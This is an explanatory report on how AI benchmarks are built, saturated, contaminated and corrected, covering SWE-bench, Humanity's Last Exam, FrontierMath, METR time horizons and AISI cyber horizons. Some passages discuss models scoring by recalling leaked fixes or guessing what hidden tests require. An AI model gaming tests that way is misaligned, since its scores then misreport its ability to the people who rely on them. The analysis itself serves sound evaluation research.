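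Even the small recent drops probably overstate the effect of contamination, because the clean set is harder. Problems that take a person over an hour make up 15% of the clean set, compared with 9% of the full set. If the top entry had kept its usual success rate at each task length, it would have scored 76.3% on the clean problems. The harder mix therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points lost. The remaining 1.6 points could come from contamination, luck, or another difference between the sets. The clean problems are largely ones whose fixes the projects later removed or rewrote, so they may not be typical.

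Wu and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on memory when problems are hard. Every top-ten entry lost more than 20% of its success rate on problems of one to four hours. But only 25 clean problems of that length remained for most entries, and the top entry's fall from 45% to 36% amounts to about two problems. The fact that all ten entries declined adds little evidence, because they were tested on mostly the same problems and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

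*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the seemingly opposite argument that contamination mainly affects easy questions, because these are more likely to appear in training data. Wu and colleagues' figures support this as far as exposure goes. They imply that, for most of the top entries, 71% of the problems that take under 15 minutes were contaminated, compared with 40% of those that take one to four hours. But exposure helps only if the model would otherwise have failed. A good programmer gains nothing from remembering a one-line fix they could easily have written themselves. This may be why recent models can recite official fixes and still do nearly as well on problems they haven't seen.

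The advantage a model gains from seeing test problems in training can also fade. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately put test problems into the training data of small models. Further training on fresh data reduced the advantage. The largest model had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

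A model can sometimes find a test's answers in the test itself, even if it never saw them in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who reviewed successful fixes on SWE-bench and found that in about a third of cases the problem's text or comments already contained the solution.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic has already done something similar for Claude Opus 4.7, screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspect problems out of the headline scores. A cleaned score is useful, but readers also need to know whether the cleaning made the test easier or harder.

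### Rewritten and fresh questions

Another way to separate memory from skill is to change the questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes how Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in 2024, replacing fixed questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with many controlled variants. A model should still solve the variants if it has learned the method rather than only memorised the answers.

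*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies the idea to MMLU by testing six models on reworded questions. Most of the models became less accurate as the wording moved further from the original. This is consistent with memorisation, but indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it.

Comparing a model with a clean copy can show whether it was trained on test questions. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), researchers deliberately trained some models that process images and text on test questions and kept those questions out of others' training. On altered questions, the contaminated models' scores fell by as much as 46%, while the clean models' scores changed fairly little. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on a commercial model because they have no clean copy of it.

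Researchers can also test for memorisation by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. Knowing the subject doesn't reveal how somebody phrased a wrong answer, so a correct guess suggests that the model memorised the question. The MMLU study flagged 72.5% of its sampled questions this way, averaged over the six models. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because wrong options often follow patterns that a model could guess from. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that this may happen even on new questions, so it compares new questions with old ones, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models filled in the hidden option much less often on the new questions. Guessing from patterns should raise both rates, so the gap is better evidence of memorisation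 than a high rate on old questions alone.

Two other methods check for memorisation by comparing a model's behaviour across contexts. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes showing the model other questions from the same benchmark first, which usually makes it more confident about an unfamiliar question but less confident about a memorised one. This method needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each word fragment, which most commercial services don't provide. *Cross-Context Verification* repeats a task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will stay the same while a reasoned one will vary. But a simple bug may have only one sensible fix, so reasoned answers may also stay the same.

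SWE Atlas, a newer set of programming tasks, compared models' successful solutions with the official ones. On the test-writing tasks, solutions from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similarity scores of 0.16 or less. Such low scores make word-for-word copying very unlikely, but a model could still have remembered the idea behind a solution.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination was consistently reliable across types of contamination and levels of access to the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that detection methods based only on a model's answers can confuse exposure to the test with the difficulty of the task or sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Word-for-word recitation can prove exposure, but no method can prove that a commercial model has not seen the test.

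### Better harnesses and larger budgets

The effect of a harness is easier to isolate, because testers can run the same model in several. Six of the top ten SWE-bench Verified entries that Wu and colleagues list used Claude 4 Sonnet, and they solved between 352 and 384 of the 500 problems, a range of 6.4 percentage points. The top score rose by about the same amount in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the test. A gain of this size between two leaderboard entries doesn't by itself show that the newer model is better, though harnesses didn't necessarily cause that rise. The effect can be much larger on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's two results differed by 36 points.

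A model given more compute per task can reason for longer, run more checks or make more attempts. The resulting gain in score is hard to separate from ability, because using extra compute well is partly a skill of the model. A fair comparison would test old and new models at each of several compute budgets. If a leaderboard shows only one score per entry, readers can't tell how much of a gain came from extra compute.

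### Training for a known target

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using the test's questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* gives the example of a model that has seen three school mathematics questions and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second may only need to recognise a familiar pattern.

Tests with automatic grading are especially easy to train for, because the grader can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens rewarded behaviour. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents this as an advantage of its 50 tasks, in which a model has to rebuild a program it can run but not read. Developers can therefore use a popular benchmark to decide which skill to train and how to reward it.

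Practice on similar tasks is the hardest of the five mechanisms to distinguish from a real gain in ability, partly because practice does teach real skills. A model trained on thousands of bugs may have become better at fixing bugs in general, or only at fixing the kind that benchmarks contain. Unlike contamination, which can leave traces such as a recited comment, practice may leave none. Fresh questions don't expose it, because a model that has practised on 10,000 similar problems will probably do well on a new one. A different kind of test of the same skill might reveal the difference, but a low score could also mean that the second test was harder.

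It is hard to say what caused the rapid 57-point gain on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's probing suggests that wholesale recitation is an unlikely explanation, but better programming, targeted practice and better harnesses could all have contributed. OpenAI's agent-assisted review also judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken. About 30 of these mainly had tests that were too lenient, and the other 170 or so had unfair tests or instructions. A model that passed every task except those 170 would score about 77%. The top score was 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of the tasks judged unfair, whether by remembering the official fix, guessing what the hidden tests required, or practicing on similar tasks.

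## How are hard tests built, and when is a test hard for the wrong reason?

A hard test is useful only if models fail it because they lack the skill it tests, not because some of its tasks are unfair, as some are on SWE-bench Pro. Some ways of making a test harder also tend to fill it with bad questions.

### Where the questions come from

Humanity's Last Exam gets its questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. The public test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird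 supports.

Questions like these are new to the models and hard to look up. But they are expensive, and it is hard to find people who can check an answer that few people know. Some contributors based questions on their own experiments, whose results a reviewer may be unable to confirm from published work.

Other tests use real work. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes two examples. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, sets 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks for a model to carry out at the command line. Scores on these tests are easier to relate to work that people want done. However, each task takes a lot of effort to prepare and run, so these tests have few tasks, and a model may have seen the public projects during training.

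Test builders can also write questions about events after a model's training ended, so that the model can't have memorised the answers. This advantage ends when developers train the next model on newer data. New questions also aren't necessarily harder, as the crowded leaderboards of LiveBench and LiveCodeBench showed.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC Prize's puzzles, requires no specialist knowledge. It is hard because models must work out what the goal is. The test's weakness is that scores depend heavily on the harness.

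### Filtering against current models

Humanity's Last Exam tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on two more models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Human reviewers then narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, and finally to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

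Filtering guarantees that a test has headroom at release, but it makes the first scores hard to interpret. The four main models used as filters scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. They scored above zero partly because a model that fails a question once may get it right the next time. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The questions were also hard for DeepSeek R1, which played no part in the filtering and scored 8.5% on the text-only questions.

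A more serious problem is that this kind of filter collects mistakes. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that did. Nobody knows the real starting rate, but the filter can turn a small error rate into a much larger one.

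Human review should catch these mistakes, but the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam asked reviewers to focus on whether a question met the guidelines, and didn't expect them to verify every worked solution in full. The organisers relied on a public bug bounty after release to find the main errors.

### Tiers, trimming and partial credit

A test with graded difficulty can distinguish among weak models as well as among strong ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes problems that range from undergraduate to research level. The hardest questions matter most but are the most expensive to write, so a test usually has few of them. After its 2026 revision, FrontierMath had 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

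It takes less work to restore headroom by removing the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and scores models on the other 40. On 27 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 61%. If both models also solved the 30 omitted questions, their scores on the full test would be 84% and 78%. Removing those questions would then widen the gap from 6 points to 11, though it is about four questions either way. The shorter test seems to separate the models more clearly, but it provides no more information about which one is better.

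Scoring rules can also create headroom. GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long documents, gives credit only when an answer meets every item on its marking scheme, and the best model scores 33%. If each task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 90% of the time would complete 35% of the tasks, while a model that met each one 99% of the time would complete 90%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore separates strong models that would score similarly under partial credit.

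All-or-nothing marking suits work that is useless unless complete. But it gives all weak models scores near zero, even if some are much closer to succeeding than others. It also magnifies mistakes in the test. If 2% of requirements are faulty, about 18% of tasks with ten requirements contain at least one faulty one, and a perfect model can fail all of those tasks.

### Who marks the answers

Automatic checking like FrontierMath's costs little and applies the same standard to every model, but it limits a test to problems whose answers a program can check, which excludes most proofs.

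Grading Humanity's Last Exam takes a little more judgement, because a model may write a fraction where the answer key has a decimal. Another model, o3-mini, decides whether the two match. Scale Labs' official leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, notes that a different judge could give slightly different results on borderline answers.

FrontierCode 2.0 relies on a judge much more. It is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, and they care about readability and design as well as whether the code runs. Cognition combines automatic tests with a rubric (a list of marking criteria) that a judge model applies. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. This comes closer to measuring what programmers want than tests alone, but the judge is predicting what a maintainer would do, so a score of 46% does not mean that maintainers accepted 46% of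 the changes.

### Human baselines

A human baseline shows what score is possible and can expose bad questions, since a question that several qualified people get wrong may be flawed. Baselines are expensive for broad expert tests because they require many specialists. No one person could sit an exam in more than 100 subjects.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90% on Humanity's Last Exam within their own fields, compared with a record of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. The results table in the paper that introduced the exam lists scores only for models. The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with the exam makers' checks, in which experts disagreed with about 15% of the answer key. It is safer not to treat the figure as a measured baseline.

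### How wrong answers lower the ceiling

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the stored answer to 100 of them is wrong. A model that answers every question correctly matches 900 stored answers and scores 90%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong stored answers, which would suggest that it had seen them. Wrong stored answers also narrow the gaps between models. If two models' true scores are 95% and 85%, and they never match a wrong stored answer, they score 85.5% and 76.5% on the test.

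A question can be falsely difficult for reasons other than a wrong answer key. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found several. For example, one chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so no solution could satisfy its conditions.

Another question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in the hardware. The auditors changed it to always, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the question's real fault may be that it didn't specify theory or practice.

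Programming tests have their own version of the problem when they reject correct work, as SWE-bench Verified did.

### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

Auditors disagree about how many of the exam's answers are wrong. Its makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the stored answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a higher figure from FutureHouse, a research organisation that compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature. The makers then commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health.

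| Audit | Subjects | Disputed answers | Ceiling if all disputed answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' general audit | All | 15.4% | 85% |
| Makers' review, several reviewers | Biology, chemistry, health | 18% | 82% |
| Makers' review, one dissent is enough | Biology, chemistry, health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | 29% | 71% |

Much of the difference between 18% and 29% seems to come from the counting rule. The test's makers argue that a single reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that supports the stored answer, and that some answers rest on laboratory experience that the literature doesn't record. This is a fair defence of some of the answers but a weaker defence of the questions, because if only a question's author can confirm the answer, nobody else can tell whether the model or the author is wrong.

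Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, and others fixed notation, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left unresolved can't all be counted as broken.

Their results give a rough estimate of how many faults did affect scores. After the corrections, most of the models they tested gained 8 to 10 percentage points on the whole text-only test, and 30 to 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Those questions must therefore make up about 26% of the text-only test. Models could already get some of them right, so the faults lowered the ceiling by less than 26 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on the original versions and 50% on the corrected ones. If about two-fifths of a perfect model's correct answers would likewise have counted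 before the corrections, it would lose about 16 points to the faults. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives about 22 points. The ceiling was therefore probably around 80%, leaving aside the 689 unresolved questions, and the makers' estimate of 85% looks slightly too high.

The corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the seven models with published scores in the same order. At scores of 20% to 40%, the faulty questions mainly made every model look worse. They matter more as models approach the ceiling, because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original 2,500 questions is 54.8%, and perhaps only 25 to 30 of the remaining 45 points are within reach.

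The corrected scores may be a little too high. Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. This method easily finds errors in the answer key when every strong model gives a different answer, but it is less likely to find errors that the models share. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score rose no more than its competitors' scores did.

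Exams with fewer contributors can have faults of this kind too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted every FrontierMath problem, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. If a third of the problems were impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored about 67%. Nobody could have seen this limit from the scores at the end of 2025, because the best model was still far below it.

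### Revising a test

Test owners can plan for errors and saturation from the start. Humanity's Last Exam now has a version called HLE-Rolling, which its makers update with corrections and new questions. The release of 17 September 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Scale Labs presents HLE-Rolling as a test researchers can switch to when models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent further gains.

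Each revision makes old scores harder to compare with new ones, and publishing questions from a private set leaves fewer in reserve. Artificial Analysis handled the comparison problem well when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It removed saturated and public questions and corrected faulty ones. It also reported that models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, which lets readers relate the two scales.

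HLE-Diamond is a more drastic revision of Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of the original on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the gap comes entirely from the knowledge half, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. An eight-point gap on 500 questions is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The separate scores are more informative than the total because they show that the exam no longer distinguishes the two leaders in reasoning.

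| Test | What the model has to do | Best score | Model | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions | 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 72% | GPT-6 Astra | 27 October |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes that maintainers would accept | 46% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 October |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete practical tasks at the command line | 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 27 October |
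| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks | 63% | GPT-6 Astra | 27 October |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the goal of unfamiliar puzzles | 62.7% or 98.6%, depending on harness | GPT-6 Astra | September |

### Easy questions, answered every time

Google DeepMind released a test in November 2026 with a different source of difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 simple prompts, many with pictures. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

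The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated at release. Kelly and colleagues also use a stricter measure that requires success across repeated attempts and related variants. On this measure the same five models score from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader.

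Most of this extra headroom may come from multiplication. If errors are independent, a model with 96% accuracy will answer correctly four times in a row 85% of the time, and a model with 98% accuracy will do so 92% of the time. The published scores are close to those figures, so the stricter measure may add little to what the leading models' ordinary error rates already imply. It does show what a small error rate means for someone who needs every answer to be right, such as a company that wants to run a process without supervision.

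Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and giving models more time to reason helps much less with images than with text. The test therefore largely measures how reliably models read pictures, although its categories also include arithmetic, common sense and following instructions.

Like Humanity's Last Exam, this test filtered its questions against models, but less strictly. An original prompt qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If every model made random errors 3% of the time, 46% of prompts would qualify by chance. Failures also had to look absurd to an ordinary person, so the collection is not a fair sample of simple tasks and can't be used to estimate how often models fail at everyday questions.

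Strict scoring makes accurate answer keys especially important. Five wrong answers in five different families would put nearly 4% of the families out of reach, which is half the gap between the leader's score and 100%. Google has published about a fifth of the prompts, so outsiders can check only those. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is also seeking more tasks through a three-week public competition, with $50,000 in prizes for those that leading models still fail.

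### Does the hard part matter to anyone?

As tests get harder, they may measure things that fewer people care about. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot to know about hummingbird tendons, yet leading models still lose most marks on HLE-Diamond for gaps in this sort of knowledge. "Humanity's Last Exam" accepts part of this objection, stating that a high score would show expert performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

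A model's score on an academic exam can be a poor predictor of its practical performance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, far below Claude Opus 5.5, but scored highest of the models Artificial Analysis tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi is an extreme case, however, and practical tests can also rank models differently from one another. Kimi scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

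Tests built on real work can be hard without being obscure. No model scored above 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, although programmers do this kind of work every day. But these tests are less precise. Three models tied for second place at 42%, about five tasks behind the leader, and with only 132 tasks, luck could explain that gap. The test was therefore already close to stagnation when it came out.

Long practical tasks also make the budget more important. When Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science to its index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap between these settings grew from 20 points on the previous version of the index to 29 on the new one. The lower score is more relevant to a customer who can't afford the highest setting.

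A test based on a particular job is the better way to find out whether a model can do that job, even if the test is small and needs a judge. An exam is still the more direct way to test a model for rare expert knowledge, if someone has checked the answers.

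## Can progress be tracked on a scale with no ceiling?

Each test described so far has a maximum score. When models approach it, the owners write a harder test and the scale starts again, which makes long-run progress hard to follow.

Researchers have tried to track progress without a ceiling in three ways: estimating the length of task a model can complete, combining many tests into one open-ended scale, and measuring how well a model predicts text. The first two still depend on tests that the best models sometimes fail. Text prediction doesn't, but it misses much of what makes a model capable.

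### How a time horizon is computed

A time horizon measures a model in hours of human work, and hours have no upper limit. To calculate one, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks, METR has only an expert's estimate of the time.

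The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at four hours, so making a task four times as long divides the odds by three. The curve continues this pattern, so the odds are even at 16 hours, which is the model's 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is about 2 hours 47 minutes.

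If the longest tasks in the suite take four hours, the 16-hour figure is an extrapolation, and small changes in the data change it substantially. If the success rate at four hours were 70% instead of 75%, the horizon would be 9.5 hours. At 80%, it would be 43 hours. The available tasks therefore limit how far progress can be measured reliably, even though the scale has no ceiling. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

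The hours in a 16-hour horizon are human working time, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between 16-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are new to each project, so their times are those of a freelancer or a recent recruit. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

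### New tasks, new trend

METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the other 26.

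The enlarged suite also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models largely overlapped. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The starting date matters at least as much, since the doubling time on the new suite was 89 days when only models released since 2024 were counted.

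### METR's update of November 2026

The November update from Kinniment and colleagues uses new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. The estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between METR's two January figures of 131 and 89 days, so it doesn't by itself show that progress sped up during 2026. It does confirm that progress is very fast, since horizons grow tenfold in a year at that rate.

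This growth makes measurement harder, as the update's title acknowledges. Another year at this rate would take the horizon to 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that long, METR would have to pay for 27,000 hours of skilled work, or about 15 person-years. It would also have to find professionals willing to spend seven weeks on a test. People are also becoming a less useful baseline, because models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

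Models are weaker at work that needs judgement, which is also the hardest work to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff reportedly found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a reviewer's opinion of whether an evaluation is useful is a much looser measurement than whether a program passes its tests. The 27-hour figure is for checkable work, and METR had earlier found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

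Errors in the human times are another concern. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time stable, also tried including the failed attempts, which made the tasks look harder and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

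### Time horizons for cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking skills. Its "narrow cyber suite" consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on 80% success instead of 50% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

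In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The newer estimate counts from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The revision may be partly due to limited data, since the earlier estimate used even fewer models. But the 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates are similar. Using five other cyber benchmarks, Peters (2025) measured a doubling time of roughly five months in June 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024.

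| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | 50% | About 7 months | 3 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | Software | 50% | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | Software | 50% | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |
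| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50% | About 5 months | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 6 times |

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either AISI trend predicted. AISI can't tell how much better, because its longest task takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. With so few failures on the longest tasks, AISI has almost no data for fitting the part of the curve where success drops off, so the upper confidence limits for both models are very high.

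Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, so the resulting horizons are a reasonable guide to the rate of progress. However, they understate what a model could do for a user who paid for more tokens. In its separate cyber range experiment, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

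### Joining many tests into one scale

A combined index doesn't need human completion times. The usual method is item-response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different tests. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that the expected score depends on the difference between them. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale.

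In a simple version, a model of ability *a* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)) on a test of difficulty *d*. Three invented models would then score as follows:

| Model | Ability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| B | 4 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| C | 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

B is as far ahead of A as C is of B. But on the easy test B and C differ by only about 1.6 points, or three questions in 200, which luck or a few errors in the answer key could easily explain. On the hard test they differ by 46 points. If C had taken only the easy test and answered everything correctly, its best-fitting ability would be infinite. So a joined scale has no top, but it can place a model only if the model still gets some questions wrong on at least one of the tests. Some models must also have taken both tests, or the program can't estimate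 how much harder one is than the other.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied this method to about fifteen cyber tests. Newly published hard tests showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that was not visible on nearly saturated tests.

Epoch AI also had to allow for tests on which full marks are impossible. It judged that about 5% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, where models must reproduce known software flaws, had descriptions that were too vague, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. Such corrections matter a great deal for scores near the maximum. Under the simple formula, a score of 94% puts a model 2.8 units above the test's difficulty if the maximum is 100%, but 4.5 units above it if the maximum is 95%. Epoch AI suspects that even 95% was too high and that CyberGym is essentially saturated. Including harder tests in the collection makes the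 ranking of the leading models depend less on such guesses.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests, so its scale changes whenever the company replaces one. Alongside version 5 in October 2026, the company launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. METR also has a combined measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

Points on a joined scale have no natural meaning. A rise of ten points doesn't mean anything has doubled, and whether progress looks like a straight line depends partly on the formula. A change in slope is more informative, but its cause may be unclear. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have deliberately pushed for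 gains, so progress in other abilities may have sped up less.

The trend for the best available model can also bend when a different company takes the lead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some observers attribute the later change to AI helping with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI. The index alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because either would produce the same bend.

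### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and be a useful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that came next in a text probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. The average, 0.77, is the model's loss on the text, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

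Measuring a model's loss on text it hasn't seen requires no answer key or human baseline. Loss can't fall below a certain level, because some of any text is unpredictable. But nobody knows what that level is, and loss is still falling.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same withheld sample of its own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later methods mainly harness it.

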